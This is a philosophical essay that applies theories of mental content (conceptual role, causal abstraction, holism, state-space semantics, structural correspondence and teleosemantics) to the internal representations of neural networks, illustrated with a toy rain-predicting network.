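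Observing the network's runs isn't enough to separate what it uses from what merely correlates with what it uses. Setting the unit for cue B (a mention of people hurrying) to 0 or 1 changes no predictions, whereas setting r to 1 in the 500 texts without dark clouds changes all 500 predictions to "umbrella". Yet the unit for cue B seems to contribute if we only observe the runs, because the network predicts "umbrella" for 290 of the 500 texts that mention people hurrying and 210 of the 500 that don't. Block's insistence on counterfactual role as well as actual role therefore has practical value here.

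Role also distinguishes two cases that mutual information could not. In the last section's rewired network, where r is 1 when the text does not mention dark clouds, r's input role has reversed but its output role hasn't. The two roles no longer match, so the network usually predicts the wrong word. If we rewired the head as well, the roles would match again and the network would regain its accuracy.

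But it's less clear which of the two roles is at fault. If the output role fixes the content, r = 1 still means rain and is wrong on 900 texts. If the input role fixes it, r = 1 means the text doesn't mention dark clouds, which is always true, and the head is misusing a correct representation. If the whole role counts, r may simply have a new content that nobody would have thought of. Block lists this problem among the standing criticisms of the theory, since actual roles include mistakes and something has to separate them from correct uses. Counting the whole role also seems to imply that a change anywhere in it changes the meaning. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, regard this holism as a serious problem for the view.

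Twin Earth has a counterpart for networks. Imagine a planet where volcanic ash falls instead of rain, and people hurry under dark clouds with umbrellas to keep it off. Suppose neither planet's texts name what is falling, and the texts are word for word the same. If we train one network on each planet's texts, with the same starting weights and the texts in the same order, the two networks will be identical. Every short-arm role is the same in both, and no intervention on either could show whether its r concerns rain or ash. Any difference between them lies in where the texts came from.

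### Copying a state from one run into another

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives a precise version of the idea that a state gets its content from its role. Its main example is the hierarchical-equality task, a version of which psychologists have used to test abstract thought in children and animals. The network receives two pairs of items, such as two shapes and two faces. It must answer "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one.

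An obvious algorithm first computes m₁, which is 1 if the first pair match and 0 if they don't, and m₂, defined the same way for the second pair. It then answers "yes" when m₁ = m₂. A network could get the right answers another way, such as by memorising them, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that it uses anything like m₁ and m₂.

The test is an interchange intervention, in which researchers run the network on one input with part of its internal state copied from a run on another input. Suppose the network sees two squares, a smile and a frown in the first run, and a square, a diamond and two smiles in the second. The algorithm predicts what should happen if we copy m₁ from the second run into the first.

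| Run | m₁ | m₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, square, smile, frown | 1 | 0 | no |
| Square, diamond, smile, smile | 0 | 1 | no |
| First input, with m₁ copied from the second | 0 | 0 | yes |

Neither ordinary run gives "yes", so if the network answers "yes" after the copying, that is a specific result predicted from the algorithm. Copying also guarantees a value that the network produces on an actual input, whereas a researcher who sets values by hand may choose one it never produces.

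In a trained network, the researchers first have to guess which part of the activations plays the part of m₁. If the guess is a direction d of length 1, they change the activations only along d:

h′ = h₁ + (h₂ · d − h₁ · d) d

where h₁ and h₂ are the activation vectors from the two runs. Take h₁ = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), as in the first section, which gives a value of 2, and let h₂ = (3, 4), which gives a value of 5. Then h′ = (2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4). Its value along d is now 5, and whatever the first run had at right angles to d is unchanged.

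The general requirement is that intervening and translating should give the same result in either order:

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The map ω takes i to its counterpart in the algorithm, and τ takes the network's states to values of the algorithm's variables. When the equation holds for all relevant interventions, H is a causal abstraction of L. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* proposes that this is what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm, with some freedom to redescribe the network's states first.

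That freedom mattered in practice. In 2024 Geiger and colleagues tested a network that had learned the hierarchical-equality task. They could not match m₁ and m₂ to groups of individual units, but they found a match after rotating the activation space, which means measuring activations along new directions instead of along the units.

### From role to content

If a child or a network implements the algorithm, then according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, we can say that the part corresponding to m₂ has the same content as m₂, so it represents that the two faces have the same expression. The part carries that information, the system uses the information to reach its answer, and the part can be wrong. For example, if both faces are smiling and we set m₂ to 0, the value is incorrect and, provided that m₁ is right, so is the answer.

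The paper's argument explicitly assumes that the inputs and outputs already have contents, so the inputs are about shapes and faces and the output means "yes" or "no". It doesn't address how they get these contents and is only about the states in between. If the same algorithm received arrows instead of faces, m₂ would be about direction instead of expression, even though its effects inside the system would be the same.

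The output role of m₁ and m₂ doesn't settle which value means "same". The answer is "yes" when the two values are equal, and this fits reading 1 as "same" in both or as "different" in both. Only the input role shows that 1 goes with a matching pair. So in this example, the content comes from the whole path from input to output, together with the contents we have assumed at each end.

A state's role also depends on how we divide up the network, as a circuit in the paper illustrates. One unit, D₁, computes whether the first pair match. Another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four items, and the output copies D₂. No unit represents m₂, whether the second pair match. But we can define a new variable that is 1 when D₁ and D₂ agree and 0 otherwise, and it equals m₂ on every input. We can also intervene on this variable. To set it to 0, we replace the rule for D₂ with "the opposite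 of D₁", and the output is then what the original algorithm would give with m₂ at 0. Described this way, the circuit implements the algorithm.

If we allow every redescription, no matter how complicated, the test becomes much weaker. A 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues applies to any network that solves the task, is large enough, and has layers that roughly preserve all the information they receive. For such a network and any algorithm for the task, some redescription makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network. Sutter and colleagues found these redescriptions very hard to learn in their experiments. But because they exist, a representation's causal role gives it a definite content only if we restrict which redescriptions count. Most work on language models allows only linear ones, which is one reason researchers look for directions.

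*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that implementation in this broad sense is easy to achieve, because each redescription gives a researcher control over the network. But it holds that a good explanation should also predict what the system does in new cases. A child who has learned the algorithm for shapes and faces, and who can tell up from down, should also manage with shapes and arrows. If the child fails, m₂ represents at most sameness within some limited domain. A redescription that doesn't match how the system works is unlikely to predict such cases.

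### Is r about rain or about dark clouds?

We can write the umbrella network as a causal model in which the first variable is whether the text mentions dark clouds, the second is r, and the third is whether the network predicts "umbrella". We could label the middle variable "the text mentions dark clouds", "it is raining" or "the next word is 'umbrella'". All three versions have the same variables and functions, so they predict the same result for every interchange intervention. We therefore can't determine which label is right by copying r from one run to another. Chalmers argues more generally that one can often swap the contents of a system's representations without changing their inferential roles.

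The meanings of the inputs and outputs help settle what r means only if they are of the right kind. Suppose the input means that the text mentions dark clouds and the output means that "umbrella" comes next. Both are about words, and nothing between them brings in the weather. Suppose instead that the input means that there are dark clouds overhead and the output means that somebody needs an umbrella. Then r's role does favour reading it as about rain, because clouds alone are no reason to need an umbrella and rain is the obvious link. But this reading relies on the assumption that the input and output are already about the weather. The disagreement about whether r is about rain has therefore become a disagreement about whether the network's inputs are about the world or only about text.

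Role can narrow down a direction's meaning further in a richer network. Suppose r is 1 when at least two of three cues are present, such as dark clouds, puddles and wet coats, and each cue is as reliable as cue A and independent of the others given the weather. Then r matches the weather in 972 texts out of 1,000 but matches any single cue in only 910. In 820 of the texts, adding or removing the mention of dark clouds makes no difference to r. This is a good reason not to say that r is about dark clouds. Fodor's conditions didn't provide this reason, since they gave no content to a direction that combined many cues. If r also led the network to predict "wet" and "soaked", and to stop predicting "sunbathing", the case for rain would be stronger. Role has ruled out the single cues but not every description of the text, since r matches "the text contains at least two of the three cues" in all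 1,000 texts.

The same difficulty arises with error. The original network implements the rule "if the text mentions dark clouds, predict 'umbrella'" exactly, but implements "if it is raining, predict 'umbrella'" only approximately, on 900 texts out of 1,000. To say that r means rain and is sometimes wrong, we have to prefer the less accurate description. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* discusses a network that almost implements the algorithm for hierarchical equality but treats one mismatched pair as the same. Another algorithm, with that exception written into it, describes the network perfectly, and under that description the network makes no errors. The paper gives two reasons for preferring the less accurate description. It may be simpler, and the larger system may treat the odd answer as a mistake and tend to correct it.

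Neither reason helps much with r. "The text mentions dark clouds" is no more complicated than "it is raining". The finished network also doesn't correct its 50 false alarms or respond to them in any other way. The loss penalised them during training, but no change to the weights could have removed them without causing more errors elsewhere, because cue B is too weak to overrule cue A. The pressure to correct them also came from the training process and the texts, not from anything r does inside the finished network.

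Long-arm role includes the weather, because it extends back beyond the text to the rain and, if people act on the network's predictions, forward to their umbrellas. But it brings back the correlation account's problem of choosing between nearer and more distant causes. Harman's normal context, which he needed for the astronaut, would have to settle that choice. This is close to Stampe's appeal to normal conditions, and we can't tell which conditions are normal from a network whose short-arm role fits rain and ash equally well.

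Many philosophers now avoid relying on inferential role alone to fix meaning. Chalmers notes that inference relates one mental state to another, whereas truth conditions relate a mental state to the world, so a theory that uses only inference must still explain how mental states get their truth conditions. He prefers a two-tier theory, in which a causal, teleological or consciousness-based account fixes the contents of simple states such as perceptions, and inferential role then fixes the contents of more complex ones, such as the concept of democracy. Unlike Block's two factors, the two tiers cover different states, and the second builds on the first.

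Applied to a language model, this would let the role of r determine its content once something else had given content to the words the model takes in. Those words have meanings in English for the people who write and read them. Critics of language models dispute whether the words have those meanings for the network, and role inside the network can't settle that question.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reaches a similar limit with a different argument. It keeps a notion of implementation that depends only on causal structure, but argues that to predict how a system will behave on unfamiliar inputs or after further training, we need to understand how it learns as well as its causal role.

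## If meaning is role, does every weight update change every meaning?

If a direction gets its content from its role in the network, then anything that changes the role may change the content, and training constantly changes roles. Philosophers first encountered this problem with people's beliefs. Fodor and Lepore point out that if a belief gets its content from its links to other beliefs, it is hard to avoid saying that all of its links count. Any difference between two people's beliefs then affects the content of every belief they have, so no two people ever share a belief. Nobody could change their mind, either. In an example from Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, I accept the sentence "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later reject it. My inferences have changed in between, so the sentence I reject no longer means what it meant when I accepted it.

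Holism is the view that a belief's content depends on its place in a whole web of beliefs. Fodor thought that arguments for holism share a form, which he called the Ur-Argument. Senor (1992) sets it out in *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*. The first two steps below come from the Ur-Argument, and the others apply it to a network.

1. At least some of a state's links to other states help to fix its content.
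2. There is no principled way to say which links do, so all of them do.
3. In a network, these links depend on the weights, and a change to any weight that leads to or from a state changes some of its links.
4. A training update changes some of these weights.
5. So no state keeps its content through an update, and two networks whose links differ anywhere share no contents.

### One update to the umbrella network

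A person can go a morning without revising most of their beliefs, but a gradient update usually changes nearly every weight, because the loss depends at least slightly on nearly all of them.

Suppose the umbrella network gives "umbrella" a probability of 0.9 when r = 1 and 0.1 when r = 0. The head computes 4.39 × r − 2.20 and converts the result into a probability. The network has seven adjustable numbers: four connections from the two cues to the two middle units, the head's weight on each unit, and the head's constant. We now train it on one text about a rainy day that contains both cues and continues with "umbrella".

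The network gave the right word a probability of 0.9, so its error is 0.1. In ordinary gradient descent, each parameter moves by the step size (here 0.1) times the error times how strongly the head's sum depends on it. The head's two weights and its constant each rise by 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01. The connections from the two cues to r, including the one from cue B that used to be 0, each rise by 0.1 × 0.1 × 4.39 ≈ 0.044, because the head multiplies r by 4.39.

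| The text mentions | r before | r after | P("umbrella") before | P("umbrella") after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dark clouds and people hurrying | 1 | 1.09 | 0.900 | 0.932 |
| only dark clouds | 1 | 1.04 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| only people hurrying | 0 | 0.04 | 0.100 | 0.121 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.101 |

One training step on one text has changed five of the seven numbers, and a second step on the same text would change the other two. Every probability is different, and r now responds slightly to hurrying people. But for every text, the more likely word is the same as before, and so is the answer from the researcher's readout, which still gives "rain" when r is at least 0.5. The numbered argument nonetheless implies that r has lost whatever content it had.

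In Block's human example of such a trivial difference, your pains lead you to say "darn" and mine lead me to say "damn", so our pains have different roles, as do our desires to avoid pain and the beliefs that interact with those desires. In a language model, almost any weight change makes a difference of this kind somewhere, because the output is a probability for every word in the vocabulary. But a developer can copy a network exactly, unlike a person, and two exact copies have all their internal roles in common.

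### Counting only some of the role

The usual reply is to reject step 2. According to molecularism, only a small part of a state's role fixes its content, and people who disagree about much else can share that part. For example, the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" would be part of the meaning of "bachelor", but the inference to "dislikes commitment" would not.

Critics object that this relies on a distinction between analytic sentences, which are true because of their meaning alone, and synthetic sentences, whose truth also depends on the world. Many philosophers think, following W. V. Quine, that no such distinction exists. Fodor and Lepore explain why it's hard to do without the distinction. The meaning of "brown cow" comes from the meanings of "brown" and "cow". Someone who believes that brown cows are dangerous will infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", but that inference comes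 from neither word, so it can't be part of the phrase's meaning. The inferences that do come from the words, such as the one from "brown cow" to "brown animal", are exactly the analytic ones. The argument also counts against holism, because it implies that a phrase's whole role can't be its meaning.

Block replies that the lack of a principled line doesn't show that every inference counts toward meaning. There is no principled line between bald men and others either, but that doesn't make everyone bald. This is a good answer to step 2, but it doesn't tell us which parts of a role matter. Block admits that after years of discussion nobody has proposed a functional description that fits all pains and nothing else, and he expects meaning to be at least as hard.

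David Lewis suggested that a state need only fit most of a role, such as any two of three inferences closely linked to a word's meaning. Suppose that in a richer umbrella network, r means "rain" if it has at least two of these three links: dark clouds raise it, it makes "umbrella" more likely, and it makes "sunbathing" less likely. Small updates would leave all three links in place, so r would keep its content. But a direction for gloomy weather would also rise with dark clouds and make "sunbathing" less likely, so it too would mean "rain". Block mentions the danger that several things may fit the looser definition.

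Another way to decide whether an update changes meaning is to check whether it changes the algorithm that the network implements. The umbrella network follows the rule "set r to 1 if the text mentions dark clouds, and predict 'umbrella' if r is 1" both before and after the update, if we round r to the nearest whole number and look only at the likelier word. These conditions are reasonable, but they reflect the researcher's decisions about which differences to ignore.

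### Similar contents instead of the same content

Harman and Block accept that the whole role matters, but they hold that contents can be more or less similar instead of simply the same or different. I can then change my mind about Bernini because what I now reject is very similar to what I once accepted. Block concedes that nobody has said what the dimensions of similarity are or how they relate to each other. But Stephen Stich had named three in 1983, in an account of how people ordinarily judge beliefs. As *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism* (Aydede 1998) describes them, two beliefs can be alike in their causes and effects, in the beliefs that surround them, and in what they refer to. Stich gave no fixed way of weighing these against each other, and he concluded that ordinary talk of content is too vague and too dependent on the observer for science.

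Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue that a notion of similarity can't replace a notion of sameness. Being in a coma is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" isn't true if Nixon is in a coma. A theory that gives "is dead" only a range of similar properties therefore doesn't determine when the sentence is true. The same problem arises for r. "It is drizzling", "it has just stopped raining" and "it is about to rain" are all similar to "it is raining", but they are true at different times. We can't count how often r is wrong until we have chosen which of these r means.

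They also argue that psychological explanation would fail if contents were only similar. Someone who wants P, and believes that P requires a certain action, will tend to do it, but only if the P they want is the P in their belief. A landscape with a tiger in it may be very similar to one without, and much of thinking consists in telling such cases apart. This objection seems weaker to me than the first, because holism allows one person's desire and belief to have the same content at a given time. As Block points out, psychologists can then generalise across people by stating laws about whatever goal a person has, without assuming that any two people share a goal.

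The objection about truth is harder to answer. The two-factor theory offers a reply, since reference can determine when a state is true and stay fixed while the role gradually changes. But then similarity of role measures only part of the content, and reference, the other part, determines whether r is wrong on a dry day.

### Could something narrower stay the same?

Philosophers use the term narrow content for the content two people share if they are exactly alike inside, even when their surroundings differ, as with a person on Earth and their duplicate on Twin Earth. Because it leaves out the outside world, narrow content may seem a good candidate for a part of meaning that could survive learning.

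Block argues that ordinary learning can change narrow content. In his example, twins grow up in different communities, one where "grug" means beer and one where it means whiskey. At ten they know so little about drink that they are exactly alike inside, so their narrow contents match. By twelve, one knows that grug is beer and the other knows that it is whiskey, and their narrow contents now seem to differ. If they do, at least one twin's narrow content must have changed, although both learned only what any teenager learns. Block notes that Michael Devitt has replied to the argument.

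We can easily set up the example with networks by training two copies of the umbrella network, one on further texts from Earth and the other on texts from the planet where volcanic ash falls. If this time the texts do describe what is falling, r will come to predict "wet" in one network and "dusty" in the other. The copies began with the same narrow contents, so if r's narrow content now differs between them, ordinary training has changed it. We could avoid this result by ignoring the links to "wet" and "dusty", but then we are again choosing which parts of the role count. Aydede argues more generally that accounts of narrow content by functional role are either destructively holistic or unable to match contents between people.

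### Meaning as position

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed state-space semantics, a way of comparing contents that applies directly to networks. In its early form, each unit in a layer was an axis that stood for some simple property, and an activation vector got its content from its position along the axes. Fodor and Lepore replied that the axes themselves need contents. Knowing that a point is high on the first axis doesn't tell us what the point means unless we know what that axis measures, which is the kind of question the theory was meant to answer.

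*Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea, 2003) reports that they also argued that layers with different numbers of units could never have the same content. An extra unit adds an axis and therefore a condition, and "wet and drinkable" doesn't mean the same as "wet, drinkable and H₂O".

In 1998 Churchland stopped holding that the axes matter. He wrote that a point's content depends partly on "its spatial position relative to all of the other contentful points within that space", and partly on its causal relations to stable features of the outside world. Relative positions don't depend on the axes, because rotating the whole space leaves every distance the same. They are also defined for layers of any size.

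This change of mind followed an experiment by Laakso and Cottrell. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, they suggest that even if we can't compare two people's experiences, we can compare neural representations by the distances between them. Shea describes how they did this with small networks that sorted colours. They trained each network to label 627 samples from the Munsell Book of Color, a standard colour atlas, as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. Each network received the samples in one of four codings, with 96, 12, 5 or 1 input units, and had a single hidden layer of 1 to 10 units.

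After training, Laakso and Cottrell showed each network all the samples again and recorded its hidden activations. They measured the distance between the activations for each of the 196,251 pairs of samples and ranked the pairs from closest to furthest apart. They then compared the rankings of two networks with a statistic that runs from −1 for a perfect mismatch to +1 for a perfect match. Scores were high for every pair of networks with at least three hidden units, whatever their input coding. Scores between input layers weren't high, so the agreement wasn't simply present in the data.

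The experiment answers the objection about different numbers of units, since it gives a clear sense in which layers of three and ten units can be alike. It is weaker evidence about content, because all the networks learned the same five labels for the same samples. Shea also cites work by Dawson and colleagues in which networks trained on the same task arrived at quite different arrangements.

The score also misses the earlier rewiring of the umbrella network, which reverses how r responds to dark clouds. This rewiring mirrors the middle layer and leaves every distance unchanged, so the score is a perfect +1, even though the network, with its head unchanged, now usually predicts the wrong word. Laakso and Cottrell would exclude this case because they compare only networks that give the same outputs. If we rewire the head as well, the outputs match again, and we can detect only through Churchland's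 second condition, the causal link to the world, that the value 1 has switched between dark clouds and their absence.

### Clusters and distances

Shea instead uses the distances to pick out vehicles, not contents. Training tends to gather a network's responses to similar samples into clusters, and each cluster is a vehicle. Its content is a feature that its samples share, that distinguishes them from other clusters, and that matters for the task. An untrained network with random weights has no such clusters and so no contents. Because the distances between clusters aren't part of what the clusters mean, two networks can share a content even if they arrange their clusters differently. On Shea's view, a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test is therefore good evidence that two networks share contents, but a low score isn't evidence that they don't.

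This gives a principled reason to ignore many weight changes. After our update, the values of r are 1.09 and 1.04 for texts with dark clouds and 0.04 and 0 for texts without, so the points have moved but the same texts still cluster together along r. Shea accepts that the number of clusters will sometimes be vague, and the theory leaves room for judgement in those cases.

He also suggests weighting distances by how much they affect the next layer. The difference on such a measure would be zero in the earlier example, where rescaling a unit changed the distances between texts but none of the predictions.

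Researchers in neuroscience and machine learning have not settled which distances to use. *Mind over metrics*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, describes the literature as "hopelessly replete with competing methods" for comparing two systems. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how such comparisons can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about the mechanisms inside brains and networks. A similarity score for two networks therefore always depends on the measure used, much as Fodor and Lepore say that any two similar things are similar in some respect.

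### Do the positions match the world?

Positions might determine what states represent, as well as tell their contents apart. If the relations between a network's states mirror the relations between things in the world, the states may represent those things, as a map represents a town. Philosophers call this mirroring a structural correspondence. The idea is appealing for language models because they receive only text, and so lack the direct causal contact with the world that correlation theories rely on.

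There is some evidence that relations among language models' internal representations mirror relations among the things represented. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, who found that three language models give similar activations to the names of similar colours. The match with a standard map of colour perception was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark found a dimension in a language model's activations along which events line up in the order they happened.

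Williams argues that a correspondence isn't enough for representation, because correspondences are easy to find. The distances between patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a far-off galaxy, but the frog's brain wouldn't represent asteroids. Language models raise a subtler problem, because the way people use colour words also mirrors the relations between colours. A model might match the colours only because it matches the words.

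He therefore adds two conditions. Later processing must be sensitive to the relations between the states, and the system must succeed at its task because those relations match the ones in the world. For the first condition, he cites an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues extracted a vector from a model as it answered that the capital of Poland is Warsaw. Adding this vector in other runs tended to turn a country into its capital, such as "China" into "Beijing", but had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams considers the result only suggestive, because it shows that adding a vector affects the output but not yet that the model computes the relations between its states.

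The second condition depends on what counts as success. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail if its task were to name the capital, but succeed if its task were to predict what people write. On Williams's account, the way the model was trained determines which task counts, so content depends on history as well as structure.

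To find out which correspondence a model uses, Williams proposes adjusting its activations to match either the real relation or the pattern of words more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves performance more. The relation and the pattern can differ, since "Australia" probably appears near "Sydney" more often than near "Canberra". Chen and colleagues did something similar in 2023. They pushed two models' activations away from a city's correct latitude and longitude, and the models became much worse at naming its country. But they didn't test a rival pattern of words, and they scored answers against the facts. On Williams's view, these models should be scored on how probable their answers were, because they had only learned to predict text.

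Even the full experiment would test the account only against the rival it included. "Sydney" may be the most common neighbour of "Australia", but "Canberra" is presumably the most common word after "the capital of Australia is". If the model does better when its activations match the true capitals, this counts against a simple pattern of neighbouring words but not against the richer pattern of what people write in answer to that question. Williams claims only that text-based models could have contents about the world on this account, and his argument supports that claim.

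Structural correspondence helps with holism because it comes in degrees. If an update moves a few points slightly, the network's map becomes a little better or worse, just as a paper map becomes a little less accurate when one street is misplaced. Either map still represents the same thing, as long as something other than exact fit determines what it represents.

### How much change is too much?

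With a graded notion, we can measure how far our single update changed the umbrella network. None of the six distances between the four kinds of text in the middle layer changed by more than about 4.5%, and pairs that were closer together than others before the update still are. No probability moved by more than about 0.03. A graded notion therefore lets us distinguish this update from a complete retraining, which step 5 of the argument treats as equally destructive.

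How much change we should tolerate depends on what we use r for. A monitor that raises an alarm when r is at least 0.5 works as before. Someone who uses the average value of r to estimate what share of texts are about rain would get 50% before the update and 54% after it, even though the texts are the same.

Updates that each stay within a tolerance can also exceed it together. Suppose we say that r keeps its meaning as long as no distance changes by more than 10%, and that each update changes some distance by 1%. Each update passes on its own, but ten updates that all stretch the same distance lengthen it by 10.5%, so the network after the tenth fails when we compare it with the original. Developers who check each version only against the previous one could therefore miss a large change. Comparing every version with one fixed original avoids this, although someone still has to choose the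 original and the tolerance.

We also can't tell from the size of a change what kind of change it is. For a text about people hurrying on a dry day, r used to be 0 and is now 0.04. We could say that r still means "rain" and has become slightly less accurate on such texts, or that it now means something slightly different. Quine and Donald Davidson thought that there is no clear difference between changing a belief and changing a meaning. Anyone who agrees with them has nothing left to settle, but anyone who disagrees needs more than the distances to choose between the two descriptions, because the distances are the same on both.

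## Does a direction mean what training selected it to track?

The network's history may show whether an update has made r less accurate or changed what it means. Suppose training kept r because it tracked rain. Then a value of 0.04 on a dry day is a small error, and r still means rain because tracking rain is still its function. In teleological, or teleosemantic, theories, a state's function fixes its content. Philosophers developed these theories mainly for animals, and the standard example is a frog catching flies.

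### Functions and malfunctions

The functions in question are the kind biologists have in mind when they say that the heart is for pumping blood. In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed that a thing has the function Z if Z results from its being there, and it is there because it does Z. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't why animals have them. Wright's definition also counts some things as functions that aren't. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man grips an electrified pole and can't let go because of the current. The current flows because he is holding on, and he holds on because the current flows, so by Wright's definition his grip has the function of letting electricity run through him.

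Many later accounts therefore require selection. Karen Neander defines an organ's function as whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, and that caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. A function that depends on past selection is called an etiological function.

Etiological functions allow for malfunction. A damaged pineal gland may be unable to secrete melatonin, but that is still its function, because selection favoured earlier glands for secreting it. Causal roles don't allow for malfunction in this way, since a gland that can't secrete melatonin doesn't have the role of secreting it. Etiological functions allow for error in the same way. A state whose function is to occur when a fly is there can also occur when no fly is there, and it is then false.

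Training history also settles a case that causal role left open. When we rewired the umbrella network so that r was 1 for texts without dark clouds, and left the head alone, we couldn't say whether r was wrong or the head was misusing it. But before the rewiring, training had fitted the head to an r that was 1 when the text mentioned dark clouds, so r is the part that malfunctions. If we had reversed the head's weight instead, the head would be malfunctioning.

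### What the frog's signal means

A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, many of which are flies. A signal from its visual system triggers the strike, and natural selection preserved this mechanism because it helped frogs get food. Teleosemantic theories all hold that the signal's content depends on this history, but they differ on which part of it matters.

Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He then raised a problem for this proposal, using ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside the bacteria pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down to low-oxygen sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. If the internal magnets have the function of indicating low-oxygen sediment, they misrepresent in this case. But we could equally say that their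 function is to indicate the local magnetic field, which they do correctly. Selection for one was also selection for the other, because the magnets indicate the sediment by indicating the field.

Dretske's solution was to require learning. If a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, there is no fixed list of cues that its state could be about instead of that thing. Barry Loewer replied that learning ends at death, so the list is then complete. For a network, the list is complete whenever its developers stop training it.

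On Ruth Millikan's theory, what a representation means depends on how it is used. A producer makes the representation, a consumer responds to it, and selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. A beaver that sees danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving helped earlier beavers when the splash coincided with danger, so the splash means danger. In the frog, the consumer is the machinery that works the tongue. It did its job when there was food where the tongue landed, so the signal means that there is frog food there. Light and retinal images don't feed frogs, so the theory can explain why the signal isn't about them. The theory also doesn't require the signal to have been reliable, only to have coincided with food often enough for frogs to benefit.

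Neander bases the frog signal's meaning on what sets it off. A visual system has the function of responding to certain things, and selection can't favour a response to something the system can't detect. Frogs' eyes don't detect nutritional value, so on her view the signal means that something small, dark and moving is there. Light reflected from the object also sets off the signal, but Neander adds that selection favoured the response to light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

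These answers differ about which snaps are mistakes. If a frog snaps at a small pellet rolled past it, the signal is false on Millikan's theory and true on Neander's. A frog can still misrepresent on Neander's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs, which are not small, dark, moving things.

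Paul Pietroski invented the kimu, colour-blind creatures, to show what is odd about Millikan's answer. A mutation makes some kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. Because the benefit comes from avoiding snorf, Millikan's theory implies that the state red things cause in a kimu means "no snorf here". But a kimu may never have met a snorf, and it will walk straight up to a red flag in a crowd of them. Millikan accepts this result and argues that a state needn't represent what causes it, since a tortoise can't see that something is nutritious but can presumably still represent its food as food.

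A wider problem is that selection seems to fit several contents equally well. Fodor imagined a pond where all flies, and only flies, are small, dark and moving. A frog that snaps at a fly there also snaps at a small, dark, moving thing, and history seems to give no reason to prefer either description. Even where these properties don't always occur together, selection favours a whole chain of effects. Suppose a change in the blood of some antelopes lets them take up more oxygen, so they can graze on higher ground, eat better and live longer. Selection favoured the change for all of these effects. In the frog, the chain includes responding to the fly's appearance, catching it and eating it.

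Millikan's and Neander's rules each pick one link, but not the same one. Manolo Martínez thinks the signal is about the natural kind that explains why the properties go together, which gives something like "fly". Karl Bergman accepts that the frog's signal has no single exact content, and compares this to ordinary vagueness. That is reasonable for frogs, whose signals nobody relies on, but less satisfactory for a developer who wants to know how often a monitor is wrong, because the number of errors depends on what the monitor's signal means.

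### Can a loss select?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, list selection as one of five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation, and argue that the training of language models meets it. The natural way to fill in this argument is that the loss selects the weights. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, illustrate why a network's training history might matter. Their invented program, SmartCredit, gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a score of 550, and she asks what makes that number an assessment of her credit-worthiness. Developers trained the program on millions of old cases, adjusting its weights to bring its scores closer to those of human credit assessors. With other training data, the same starting network could have ended up estimating people's political affiliation.

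The umbrella network shows how a loss selects connections. Suppose that before training, the connection from cue A to r is 0, the head multiplies r by 1, and the network gives "umbrella" a probability of 0.5 on every text. By the update rule from the last section, each text that mentions dark clouds pushes the connection up by an amount proportional to 0.5 if the next word is "umbrella", and down by the same amount if it isn't. In 1,000 texts, 450 push it up and 50 push it down, so it grows. A cue unrelated to the weather, such as a mention of Tuesday, would get 250 pushes each way, which cancel out. So the connection from cue A is there because "umbrella" tends to follow mentions of dark clouds.

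The pushes balance once the network is trained. The trained network gives "umbrella" a probability of 0.9 when the text mentions dark clouds, so 450 texts each push up by 0.1 and 50 each push down by 0.9. If we halve the connection, the probability falls to 0.5 and the net push is upwards again. This resembles what biologists call maintenance selection, which removes harmful mutations after a trait has spread through a population.

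Gradient descent isn't exactly like natural selection. Natural selection acts on a population of varied animals, some of which leave more offspring. Gradient descent changes a single network that has no competitors, so a strict reading of "selection" would exclude it. Some philosophers have loosened the term for reasons unrelated to AI. Justin Garson, who was thinking of connections between neurons, argues that keeping some things and losing others is enough for selection, even if nothing copies itself.

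Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, avoids the dispute by listing learning as a separate source of functions. An output is a stabilised function of a system if producing it

1. contributed directly to the evolutionary success of such systems,
2. contributed, through learning from feedback, to the system's disposition to produce it, or
3. contributed directly to the survival of the system, where the system is an organism.

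Outcomes that are only close to the target can count under the learning condition, which suits gradient descent because it improves a network by making it less wrong. For representation, Shea also requires that the system reach the outcome from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and that its internal parts be related to the environment in a way that explains how it does so, such as by correlation. The umbrella network is far too simple to be a good example, but a language model that completes sentences about the weather in thousands of phrasings plausibly meets the first requirement.

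All these versions narrow down what r might mean. They exclude the hurrying people because those people played no part in keeping r.

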